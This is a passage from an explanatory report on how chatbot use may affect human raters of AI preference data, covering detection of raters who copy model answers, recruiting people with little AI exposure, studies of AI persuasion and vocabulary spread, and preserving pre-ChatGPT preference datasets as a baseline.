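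Recording the screen is a much greater privacy risk than recording typing. Screenshots can capture a rater's messages and passwords. In a project like the one Cox described, they would also copy ChatGPT users' conversations into another company's files, and those conversations sometimes contain personal details that OpenAI's filter has missed. Xu and Malkin treat screen recording as a last resort. They suggest that platforms offer locked browsers, like those some universities use for exams, which block other programs during the task. Locked browsers collect less than a recording does, but they can't stop a rater from using AI on a phone.

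Only a supervised room, where raters use company computers and leave their phones outside, keeps them from using AI on their own devices. One supervisor for every ten raters adds about 10% to the wage bill if everyone earns the same, before the cost of the room and travel. Nobody has to record what raters do on their private computers. But the arrangement excludes people who live far away, care for children or work odd hours, and being watched may itself change how people rate. A room makes sense for a small random share of the items, or for expert judgments that are expensive anyway, but it would be hard to justify for every label in a large project.

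### Raters who agree because they copied

A developer can also check the labels for signs of copying. This is the most promising check when raters only choose an answer and write nothing, because it doesn't need text or a record of activity on the rater's computer. It builds on peer prediction, a family of methods that score people by comparing their answers with each other's rather than with a list of correct answers.

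Simple agreement is a bad score because two raters who always click A agree perfectly. One standard method takes how often two raters give the same answer to the same item and subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway, measured by how often one rater's answer to an item matches the other's answer to a different item. Raters who always click A then score zero, while those who respond to what is in the items score above zero.

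Comparing raters' answers on the same item with their answers on different items doesn't catch raters who all copy one model. Their answers match on the same item and vary from item to item, as they would if the raters had read carefully and shared the same standards. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method by having the developer ask a model to label the items too, group them by that label, and compare different items only within a group. The score then measures how much two raters agree beyond what the model's answer would predict.

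Suppose four raters judge 20 pairs of responses, and the developer's model prefers A in ten and B in the other ten. Ana and Ben read every response. In each group of ten, they each side with the model six times and agree with each other eight times. Cal and Dee both ask the same model, which gives them the answers it gave the developer.

| | Ana and Ben | Cal and Dee |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the same pair | 0.80 | 1.00 |
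| Agreement on different pairs, all 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary score | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Agreement on different pairs, within a group | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Adjusted score | 0.28 | 0.00 |

The 0.52 is the chance that a randomly drawn answer from Ana matches a randomly drawn answer from Ben in the same group. It is the sum of 0.6 × 0.6, the chance that both side with the model, and 0.4 × 0.4, the chance that both go against it. The ordinary score ranks the two copiers first, but the adjusted score puts them at zero because, once the developer knows the model's label, Cal's answers contain no further information about Dee's.

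The check depends heavily on guessing the right model. Suppose Cal and Dee had used a different chatbot, one that disagrees with the developer's model on two pairs in each group. They still agree with each other every time, but their agreement on different pairs within a group falls to 0.68, so their adjusted score is 0.32, higher than Ana and Ben's. Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with each model that raters are likely to use and keeping each rater's lowest score. This helps only if the list includes the model the raters used.

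The researchers tested the method on 10,461 real comparisons of AI responses, after replacing some of the raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. A randomly chosen real rater outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65–70% for four older methods. The method nearly always beat the ordinary score even when the developer's model labelled only half of the questions.

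A cheat still scores higher than a real rater 15% of the time. Some of the real raters may have been cheating too, or had harder items. Real cheats may also be harder to detect than simulated ones. The main guarantee covers raters who copy or guess on a fixed share of items, but not those who form an opinion and then change it after consulting a chatbot. A more basic problem for preference data is that the score rewards agreement with other people. A religious rater in a mostly secular group may score badly for giving an honest opinion that few others share. An honest rater who always agrees with the model will score zero. The scores are useful for deciding whose work to examine or estimating how much of a dataset was copied, but they aren't good enough to justify dismissing anyone.

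### What it costs to find people who will work unaided

All these measures assume that people will accept the rule if the developer can enforce it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has had trouble finding people who will agree to work without AI. In early 2025 it paid experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on their own projects, randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI. When it began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers at $50 an hour, more people declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

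Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR concluded that its results didn't reliably measure how much AI speeds programmers up, and began redesigning the study.

The lower pay probably contributed to this, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reluctance was due to AI. METR also thinks the problem affected only a minority of programmers and tasks. Giving up AI is much easier for choosing between two letters than for a long programming job. But a developer who needs experts to compare code is recruiting from the same group of people. If a careful comparison takes ten minutes, 1,000 of them cost about $8,300 at $50 an hour and $25,000 at $150. The second figure is a more cautious budget for unaided work,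 though METR's experience doesn't show that $150 an hour would still be enough.

Raters could distort preference data by skipping tasks, even if nobody breaks a rule. In the project that Cox described, contractors choose their tasks from a dashboard. If they can't use AI, they may skip the long and technical ones, and the developer would end up with unaided labels mostly for easy items. The software should assign items at random and record the ones that raters skip or abandon. The developer should also pay raters for time spent on items they couldn't finish, since otherwise they would lose the most pay by being honest about the hardest items.

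## Recruiting raters with little exposure to AI

Rules about AI at work don't change what raters read and use at home, so one proposal is to recruit people who have hardly used AI, in the hope that chatbots haven't shaped their preferences. This is worth doing only if exposure to AI changes people's judgments for long enough to affect their ratings, and if a developer can find people with little exposure. There is good evidence that AI can shift opinions and word choice, but much less that everyday use changes which response people prefer. People with no exposure are probably very rare.

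### How long a chatbot's influence lasts

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that favoured one answer. Their paragraphs took the assistant's side twice as often as those of people who wrote without AI, and they also reported that opinion as their own significantly more often.

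*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes one in which GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of standardised tests while people wrote about them. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the model's arguments as a list had a weaker effect. In the other experiment, telling people about the bias, either beforehand or afterwards, did not reduce the shift.

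Those experiments measured opinions only in the short term. Two studies that followed people for about two weeks found little sign that the effects faded. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), which had 400 participants, a conversation with an AI made people score higher on intellectual humility than a control group, and the difference was the same 14 days later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports changes that were still present after two weeks, but it had only 53 participants.

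Over longer periods, most of the effect disappears. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), GPT-4o argued for a political position, and 36–42% of its effect on people's opinions remained a month later. The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants had text conversations, lasting a median of 14 minutes, with an AI or a person arguing for a position on a British policy issue. The researchers contacted them again five to ten months later, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

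A single conversation therefore probably has little effect on someone's ratings a year later. But a rater who uses a chatbot every day never has ten months away from it, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world effect may depend on how often people talk to AI. However, the models in the political studies had instructions to persuade people, and most everyday use, such as asking for a recipe, doesn't involve persuasion.

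An AI can also influence people without arguing. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw the answer of an AI that was biased towards one of the two. They could then change their answer, and did on 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed. The study found that working with the biased AI increased people's own bias. This task resembles rating more closely than a political debate does, because the AI gave only its verdicts.

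### Words that people pick up

The best evidence that ordinary chatbot use affects people comes from their speech. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) identified words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", and counted how often they appeared in unscripted podcasts. It estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than estimated. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common.

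The effect varied between groups and over time. "Delve" rose by about a third in podcasts on education and business but fell slightly in sports podcasts. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found AI-associated words becoming more common in science and technology podcasts, but warns that rural sermons would probably show no change. Later, "delve" fell to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts, around the time the public learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, while "boast" and "showcase" stayed more common.

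The fall suggests that exposure can also turn people against a model's habits. A rater who has read a hundred responses that end with an offer of help may mark down a good response for ending the same way. Developers therefore can't correct for exposure by assuming it always favours the model.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with an AI. The AI used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures without the AI present. They used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When they had to choose between the two words, they picked the AI's on 63% of trials. This choice resembles a preference label, since people chose between two options without the AI present. But only a few minutes had passed, and people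 probably don't care much whether they say "mug" or "cup".

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) studied real conversations with ChatGPT and found that people adapted their style to it about as much as they would to another person, so they don't seem unusually susceptible to chatbots. But friends and colleagues influence us in many different directions, while a few models talk to hundreds of millions of people in much the same voice. Averaging over many raters therefore won't remove the habits they picked up from those models.

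Models' habit of overusing certain words may have started with raters. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites evidence that the habit comes from RLHF. If earlier raters rewarded these words and later raters have grown used to them, each round of feedback could reinforce the habit.

### What PRISM says about AI use and preferences

Participants in PRISM's survey reported how often they used language models, so the data can show whether frequent users want different things from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale tested this with regressions that also included age, gender, education and other characteristics.

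People who used language models less than once a year were 7 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for equality or social justice. Weekly users were 8 points more likely than daily users to object to AI influencing people's opinions, but people who used AI less than once a year did not clearly differ from daily users, so objections didn't simply decline as use increased. Among the small group who mentioned guardrails on AI, those who said they were very familiar with language models were 23 or 24 points less likely to favour them, depending on how the researchers counted mixed views. Having used a language model directly made no detectable difference to any of the values the researchers tested.

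These results are weak evidence of an effect. Only the two coefficients described above, out of 47 for frequency of use, are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about that many. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call the analysis exploratory. PRISM also came out in 2024, so even its daily users had known ChatGPT for less than two years. In addition, what people say they want is a poor guide to which response they choose.

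None of the studies described here had heavy AI users and non-users label the same pairs of responses, which would be the most direct test of whether exposure matters for preference data. Without that test, the case for recruiting unexposed raters rests mostly on an analogy with political opinions and vocabulary.

### Who is left to recruit

AI use is already common among the people who do this kind of work. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (Ivanova, Fedorova and Artemova, 2025) surveyed 301 writers from 49 countries on Toloka, a platform where people produce training data for AI. It found that 73% used chatbots, most of them often or almost always. Only about 40% of those invited responded, so the share in the whole pool could be higher or lower. The figure is also old, since some of the responses date from January 2025 or earlier.

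Ivanova and colleagues found that age, gender and education did not predict which writers used chatbots. The writers' professional environment and outlook on creative work mattered more. A developer therefore can't find non-users among similar writers just by recruiting older people or people without degrees.

Even someone who has never used a chatbot will have read text written by one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites estimates that people used a language model on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that models modified 22% of the content of computer science papers. Few raters read such papers, but people also use AI for everyday writing.

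For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs giving their political opinions and then edit AI versions. The writers left the AI's text unchanged 77% of the time, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI thought the writers of the AI versions were more confident and more educated. The readers' ratings also varied less across the AI paragraphs than across the human ones on most of the qualities measured. Someone who reads such paragraphs every day could come to expect the same polish from any good answer, even without knowing that a model helped write them.

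A questionnaire can't screen for indirect exposure to AI writing, because the people a developer wants to recruit are the least able to recognise it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to decide whether articles were written by a person or an AI. Four participants who never used language models, or didn't use them for writing, labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, which is barely better than chance. Their confidence still averaged 4 out of 5. Only judgments collected before chatbots existed are certain to come from people with no indirect exposure to them.

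### Why screening lets the wrong people in

A developer could set a lower standard and look for people who have rarely used a chatbot themselves. But applicants want the job and can easily understate how much they have used one.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 100 of them have had little direct exposure to AI. Ninety of these say so. Of the other 900, one in ten falsely claims little exposure to qualify, which makes another 90. The developer admits 180 people, and half of them are regular users.

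The cost of screening per admitted rater is

cost per admitted rater = cost of screening one applicant / share of applicants admitted

If screening takes ten minutes and pays $30 an hour, it costs $5 per applicant. The developer admits 18% of applicants, so screening costs about $28 per person admitted. Half of those admitted don't meet the standard, so each rater who does costs about $56. The table shows how this cost changes with the mix of applicants, assuming that 90% of those with little exposure always say so.

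| Applicants with little exposure | Others who falsely claim it | Exposed among those admitted | Cost per admitted rater | Cost per rater with little exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | $28 | $56 |
| 10% | 2% | 17% | $46 | $56 |
| 27% | 10% | 23% | $16 | $21 |
| 2% | 10% | 84% | $43 | $278 |

The third row uses the share of non-users among the Toloka writers, and the last row shows what happens if almost everyone uses AI. Reducing false claims greatly increases the share of suitable raters on the panel without changing the cost per suitable rater. The cost per person admitted rises only because fewer unsuitable people get in, so the cost is spread over fewer people.

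The best way to reduce false claims is probably to hide what the developer is looking for. The survey can ask about AI alongside video calls, maps and online banking, and pay everyone for completing it. An advertisement for "people who don't use ChatGPT" would encourage false claims.

A panel in which half the raters are regular AI users also makes the effect of exposure look smaller. If 70% of regular users and 58% of people with little exposure prefer response A, 64% of the panel will prefer it. Comparing the panel with regular users would then show a difference of 6 points instead of the true 12.

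### People who avoid AI are different

Even perfect screening would select people who differ from AI users in other ways. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research finding that men, younger people and more educated people tend to view AI more favourably. Non-users may also have lower incomes or distrust technology companies. Some of these differences could affect ratings directly. In the PRISM regressions, men were about 12 points less likely than other participants to ask for a friendly or supportive AI, and people with a graduate degree were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Both differences are larger than the two associated with frequency of use.

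Suppose 65% of people over 55 prefer plain answers without headings, compared with 45% of younger people, and that using AI has no effect on either group. If 60% of a panel of non-users are over 55, 57% of the panel will prefer plain answers. If only 15% of the developer's usual raters are over 55, 48% of them will. The developer might conclude that using chatbots had made people like headings, when age explains the whole 9-point difference. Attitudes toward AI could distort the comparison in the same way, since people who like AI tend to accept more of its wrong suggestions.

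Excluding regular users of AI would also exclude people who are good at recognizing AI-written text. Russell and colleagues asked five people who often used language models for writing or editing to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or by AI. Half were by AI. The majority vote was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or written with instructions to sound human. The five had no training or feedback during the study. They noticed overused words such as "crucial", formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings, whereas people with little experience of language models were suspicious of any unusual word or neutral tone.

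Recognising AI writing is a useful skill in a rater because someone who has seen a formula many times can tell when a response relies on it. A newcomer may find the same response fresh and well organised, and a model trained on newcomers' choices could become more formulaic. However, recognising AI writing isn't the same as judging its quality, and nine people are too few to establish how common the skill is among heavy users. Russell and colleagues also recruited four of the five because their backgrounds were similar to that of the first, who had done very well. One of the five later caught only 17% of articles by a newer model, o1-pro.

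*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* found no consistent relationship between people's attitudes to AI and their ability to identify its writing. A developer who wants experienced raters therefore needn't recruit AI enthusiasts, and could look for people who use chatbots heavily at work but are critical of the results.

A model trained only on the preferences of people who avoid chatbots may suit its users badly, since nearly all of them have had direct exposure to AI. Some preferences that people acquire through exposure are also worth keeping because they are better informed than the ones they replaced. For example, someone who relied on a confident answer and later found it was wrong may now prefer answers that cite their sources. Developers have more reason to worry about preferences that people acquired just from seeing the same style so often.

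### Measuring exposure instead of excluding it

A developer can record every rater's exposure to AI and include the whole range in the panel, instead of trying to recruit only unexposed raters. The survey should ask which chatbots people use, how often, for what purposes, and how long they have been using them. Purpose matters because using a chatbot to fix code is a different kind of exposure from using one to write letters.

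If 400 people at each of four levels of AI use label the same pair of responses, the margin of error on the difference between two levels is about 7 percentage points. A steady change from the lowest level to the highest would be better evidence of an effect than a gap between the two extremes, though not proof, because people who use AI more also differ in other ways. But recording exposure takes only a few minutes per rater, and it lets the developer keep experienced people on the panel and check later whether their labels differ.

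Reweighting can remove some of the other differences. In the headings example, the developer could give less weight to non-users over 55 and more to younger non-users, until older people made up 15% of the total, as they do among the usual raters. The share preferring plain answers would then fall from 57% to 48%, and the false effect of AI exposure would disappear.

Reweighting makes the results less precise, because a few people count for a lot. Here, 1,000 labels from non-users would be worth only about 540 unweighted ones. It also works only for characteristics the developer has recorded. If non-users prefer plain answers because they distrust technology companies, adjusting for age won't reveal it.

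Random assignment also deals with the unrecorded differences. Companies that run recommender systems often keep a holdout group, a small random share of users who don't receive the recommendations or a new version of them, to compare with everyone else. A chatbot developer could similarly keep a random 1% of users on the old model for six months after releasing a new one, then invite people from both groups to rate the same pairs of responses. Because assignment was random, a difference in ratings would be good evidence that the new model had influenced people, as long as similar kinds of people in each group accepted the invitation.

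However, this would measure only the difference between the two models and miss any habit they share. Users in the holdout group can also talk to a competitor's chatbot, which would make the difference smaller. And the developer would have to deny some customers the new model for months, which may be hard to justify if it is safer or more accurate.

A developer without a chatbot of its own could pay people to stop using AI for a while. Suppose it recruits 800 daily users and gives a random half of them $50 each to stop for a month, which costs $20,000 before it pays for any ratings. Everyone then labels 20 pairs in which one response has the headings and closing offer typical of a chatbot. Suppose the people paid to stop choose that response 4 percentage points less often. If 30% of them kept using AI anyway, the effect on those who did stop is about 4/0.7, or 5.7 points. With 20 labels per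 person, the margin of error on the 4-point difference would be roughly 3 points, if raters' tastes don't vary too widely.

The heaviest users might refuse to take part, as some of METR's programmers did when asked to work without AI, so the result would apply mainly to people willing to go without it. A month may also be too short. More than a third of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month, and the effects of years of daily use might take longer to wear off than those of one conversation. If the two groups gave the same ratings, the developer could conclude that a month's break makes little difference, but not that years of using chatbots had left raters' preferences unchanged.

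## Preserving and using human judgments from before chatbots

It may be too late to find raters who have never read a chatbot's writing, but many human judgments survive from before chatbots were common. Developers can keep some of these as a baseline set, which today's models can't have influenced. Comparing the baseline with new judgments of the same responses can show whether people now judge them differently, though finding out why takes further comparisons.

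### Where to draw the line

The usual dividing line is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran an AI-writing detector on about 490,000 English-language web pages. In collections from 2021 and 2022, it flagged about 1% of pages with .com addresses, probably mostly false alarms. In July 2026, it flagged 10% of a sample of 10,000 pages, and over a third of the pages in that sample published since ChatGPT's release.

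Many people use an earlier cutoff, the end of 2021. In an article on dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, the researcher Maurice Chiodo treats data collected before 2022 as almost free of generative AI. The extra margin helps because some people were already using GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and because a record marked only "2022" may date from December. Neither date guarantees human authorship, since the Associated Press was publishing automated reports on company earnings in 2015 (Pant, 2025, *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset*).

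The stricter rule can also discard useful data. Anthropic published HH-RLHF, one of the largest early preference datasets, in April 2022, and may have collected some of it that year. A reasonable compromise is to accept judgments with an exact date before 30 November 2022, and to accept those without an exact date only if they were made in 2021 or earlier.

A judgment has to be dated by when the person made it. An answer posted on Reddit in 2019 may have votes from 2024, and the date on a file may only show when someone copied it. AIKosh, an Indian government catalogue, lists *Anthropic HH-RLHF* as last updated on 17 August 2026, more than four years after Anthropic published the data. Data written and rated by people can still be too recent. For OpenAssistant, listed in GitHub's *awesome llm human preference datasets*, people wrote 161,000 messages and gave 461,000 quality ratings after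 ChatGPT's release, so their ratings don't belong in a baseline set.

### The comparison with old steel

On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald compared data collected before 2022 to steel made before the first nuclear tests in 1945. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air or oxygen, so steel made after the tests picked up radioactive fallout from the air. People building sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, often from warships. The hull of the USS Indiana, for example, became part of a shielded room in Richland, Washington (Pant). In March 2023, John Graham-Cumming, now on the board of the internet company Cloudflare, set up a website for content from before AI writing was widespread.

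Comparing old ratings to old steel explains why people want to keep them, but the comparison is imperfect. An instrument can measure the radioactivity of a steel plate, but a click on response A doesn't show whether chatbots shaped the rater's taste. Old steel also does the same job as new steel, but an old judgment reflects how people understood the question at the time.

The amount of AI writing is still growing, whereas fallout declined after a 1963 treaty stopped most nuclear tests in the atmosphere. New steel is now clean enough for most purposes, and Pant notes that manufacturers can make new low-background steel for detectors that require it. The nearest equivalent for ratings is a new label collected in a supervised room, though supervision can't undo a rater's earlier exposure to AI writing.

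### What survives

| Data | Amount | Date | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summarisation data | About 65,000 comparisons | Published 2020 | Early OpenAI models, and some people |
| OpenAI's WebGPT data | Nearly 20,000 comparisons | Published 2021 | GPT-3 models that could search the web |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | About 170,000 comparisons | Published 2022 | Anthropic's own models |
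| Reddit votes | 385,000 comparisons in one dataset | Check each record | People |
| Stack Exchange votes | 10 million questions with at least two answers | Check each record | People |
| Opinion surveys | Decades of interviews | Since 1972 for the oldest here | No responses to compare |

Each source suits different questions. Researchers can use the summarisation data to test whether people still make the same trade-off between a short summary and a complete one, and the WebGPT data to test whether people still judge long, sourced answers in the same way. In HH-RLHF, raters talked with a model and chose the more helpful response at each step. In a separate part of the project, raters chose the more harmful response. These three datasets are the closest to modern preference data.

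Human judgments from before chatbots are independent of today's models but not of all models. HackerNoon's *helpful and harmless ai alignment training improves performance*, a repost from Anthropic's paper, describes three batches of HH-RLHF data. The first came from Anthropic's initial models, the second from responses that early preference models had helped select, and the third from models that Anthropic retrained roughly weekly on new feedback. The third batch has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. Its raters had never used ChatGPT, but those who talked to Anthropic's models for weeks had more direct exposure to AI than almost anyone else at the time.

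Votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange avoid this problem because people wrote the answers. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset pairs Reddit comments that answer the same question, in 18 subject areas from cooking to legal advice. But voters can often see a comment's score, which may sway them, and an early comment has more time to collect votes. These votes are better evidence of what a community rewarded than of what one careful reader would choose. A developer also needs scores copied before the cut-off, or a record of when people voted, to exclude later votes.

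Opinion surveys can show how fast values were changing before chatbots, though not which of two responses people prefer. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) cites the General Social Survey, which covers 1972 to 2024. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) used the World Values Survey to follow 40 countries from about 1999 to 2023. The latest interviews in both surveys took place after ChatGPT's release, so a baseline set should leave them out.

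### Keeping the files usable

A developer's own old ratings may be more valuable than any public dataset, provided the developer can still find the instructions given to the raters. The first step is to save the files exactly as they arrived, including labels that the team later rejected. The developer then calculates a checksum for each file, a short code derived from its contents, and stores it separately. If anyone later changes even one label, a recalculated checksum won't match the stored one.

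A checksum can't show that the original label was right. Pant gives a hypothetical example in which a local news report from 8 April 2019 puts attendance at a meeting at 300, an editor corrects it to 30 the next day, and the archive exports both versions in 2025. Keeping only one number or one date would lose part of that history. For ratings, this means keeping the original label and any correction, each with its own timestamp.

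The archive also needs the instructions and everything the rater saw. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), Arhin, Baldini and colleagues relabelled three datasets of toxic text and found that the same text could receive different labels in different contexts. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) provides questions for documenting labelling work, such as how the team chose the task's wording and what it assumed about its raters. In one example, the team assumed that people who said they knew English and social media well would have enough context to judge toxicity. A later team would need to know about that assumption before recruiting comparable raters.

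Such details are hard to recover afterwards. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites 2023 work by Belz and colleagues on why researchers couldn't assess whether earlier human evaluations were reproducible. The title of one of their papers lists unresponsive authors and experimental flaws among the reasons.

Every file should have a record of what the raters agreed to and what the licence allows, because permission to store data doesn't necessarily cover sharing it or training on it. Lambert warns that the default terms of contracts with data companies often prohibit open release, and reports that as of 2026 no open model has fully open human preference data published together with the methods used to collect it. Developers who want a baseline for 2030 should therefore archive this year's ratings properly too, since they will predate later systems even though they don't predate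 chatbots.

Finally, the developer should keep part of the baseline set unpublished, because a model may train on anything public. If a model has seen the old labels, it could repeat them to a rater who secretly consults it, making today's raters appear to agree with the original ones. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) published only a sample of the 866 questions in their test of how well models represent the past. They think it is already too late for a truly secret test, because the answers come from public books. It is also too late to keep HH-RLHF and the other public datasets secret.

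*Chronologic* also checked for memorisation by removing obscure names from passages in 16 books and asking four models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts. A developer can run the same test on old responses, though a model that can't fill in the gaps may still have absorbed the preferences behind the labels.

Storing the judgments costs almost nothing, since even 170,000 comparisons are only text. Most of the expense is staff time spent tracing instructions and permissions, which takes longer as people leave the company.

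### Asking today's raters the old questions

To use the baseline set, the developer gives a random sample of old pairs to today's raters, with the old instructions and, if possible, a copy of the old interface. The raters shouldn't see the old labels or know that the purpose is to detect change. The developer then measures how often the new raters agree with the original raters and compares that rate with how often the original raters agreed with each other.

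Suppose 1,000 pairs each have labels from two original raters, who agreed on 75% of the pairs. Two of today's raters label each pair again, and an old label matches a new one 70% of the time. The meaning of that 5-point drop depends on how often today's raters agree with each other.

Let p be the share of the original rater population who would prefer response A in a given pair, and q the share of today's. Two original raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and an original rater agrees with one of today's with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Combining these and averaging over all the pairs gives

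average of (p − q)² = (old agreement + new agreement) / 2 − agreement between old and new

The square root of this is the typical change in the share who prefer A. The table shows two cases with the same 70% match.

| | Tastes changed | Raters got careless |
|---|---|---|
| Original raters with each other | 75% | 75% |
| Today's raters with each other | 75% | 66% |
| Original raters with today's | 70% | 70% |
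| Average of (p − q)² | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Typical change in the share preferring A | 22 points | 7 points |

In the first case, today's raters are as consistent as the original ones but often have different preferences. A 5-point fall in agreement then corresponds to a shift of about 22 points on a typical pair. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on the fall is about 2 points, so the typical shift is probably between 17 and 26 points. In the second case, today's raters have the same preferences as the original ones but click at random on a fifth of the items.

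If each label takes three minutes and raters earn $30 an hour, these 2,000 new labels cost $3,000. The calculation requires at least two original labels per pair, which many old datasets don't have. The public HH-RLHF files, for example, give only one label per pair. Raters in Wu's choice-blindness study matched those labels on only 56% of pairs, but without a second original label, we can't tell how often the original raters would have matched each other.

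### Why a change doesn't point to AI

Even the first case doesn't show that chatbots changed anyone's preferences. The original raters may have been American contractors in their thirties, while today's may be students in several countries. Facts also change. A response that named Boris Johnson as the British prime minister was correct in 2021, but a rater today would reject it because it is out of date.

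Norms were changing long before chatbots. *ChronoCulture* (2026) gives the example of a survey question, asked in France, about whether concern for the environment's future has crowded out concern about jobs and the cost of living. The most common answer was "agree" in 2010 and "disagree" in 2020. Relabelling a comparison between a response that puts jobs first and one that puts the environment first could pick up a change like this, which a developer might blame on AI.

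Some disagreement is just inconsistency. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled phrases from research papers, and each set included 80 hidden repeats. One person gave the same label on 61 repeats and the other on 67. The second person also labelled two batches on different days, and called 5.6% of the phrases from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the other.

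The time between raters' labels may also affect how often they agree. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) studied three native speakers who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.98 for tweets they labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. If the original raters labelled the same items on the same afternoon, their agreement may be unusually high, and the formula will overestimate how much tastes have changed since. The developer can check by having some of today's raters label the same items weeks apart.

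### Comparisons that narrow the causes

An editor should first set aside pairs whose correct answer depends on the date, or give raters a note of the facts at the time of the original labels. The best comparison comes from having the original raters judge the pairs again, if enough of them will come back. Their earlier labels show what the same people preferred before chatbots, so differences in recruitment can't explain a change.

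*Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), a study of COVID-19 misinformation, used both new and returning raters. It ran the same judging task four times, a month apart, from May to August 2020. It excluded earlier participants from the last round and separately invited people from earlier rounds to return. The MTurk platform assigned the items, so returning participants usually received different ones the second time. A developer relabelling old pairs should control the assignment so that people see their own items again. After several years, few are likely to remember their answers.

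The developer can also compare features typical of chatbots with features that aren't. For example, in some old pairs, one response might end with an offer of help, as chatbots' answers often do. In others, one response might open with a question, which chatbots do no more often than people.

| Raters | Feature | Chose it originally | Choose it now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Closing offer | 45% | 57% | 12 points |
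| Original, returning | Closing offer | 45% | 54% | 9 points |
| Original, returning | Opening question | 45% | 48% | 3 points |

The original raters who agreed to return moved 9 points towards closing offers, so about 3 of the 12 points probably come from recruiting different people. They also moved 3 points towards opening questions, a rough estimate of ordinary drift. Subtracting that drift leaves about 6 points that chatbots might explain. But customer-service emails may also have made closing offers seem more normal, and the returning raters may not be typical of the original group.

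Long-running surveys can help show whether chatbots have changed people's values. If support for some principle was already rising by 1 point a year from 2005 to 2021, a further 4 points by 2025 needs no new explanation. A sudden break in the trend could reflect the influence of chatbots, but it could also reflect the pandemic and its aftermath, which fall in the same years. Comparing today's raters by how much they use AI provides another check, though people who avoid chatbots may also differ from heavy users in other ways.

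### Can a model stand in for old raters?

Raters from before chatbots can't judge new responses, but a language model trained only on old text could in theory do so in their place. Several such models exist. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest they know of in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text published before 1931.

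Even this model shows later influence. Despite the team's filters, it learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. To make it conversational, the team also trained it on scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they acknowledge inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period. After this training, an earlier, smaller version spoke in lists.

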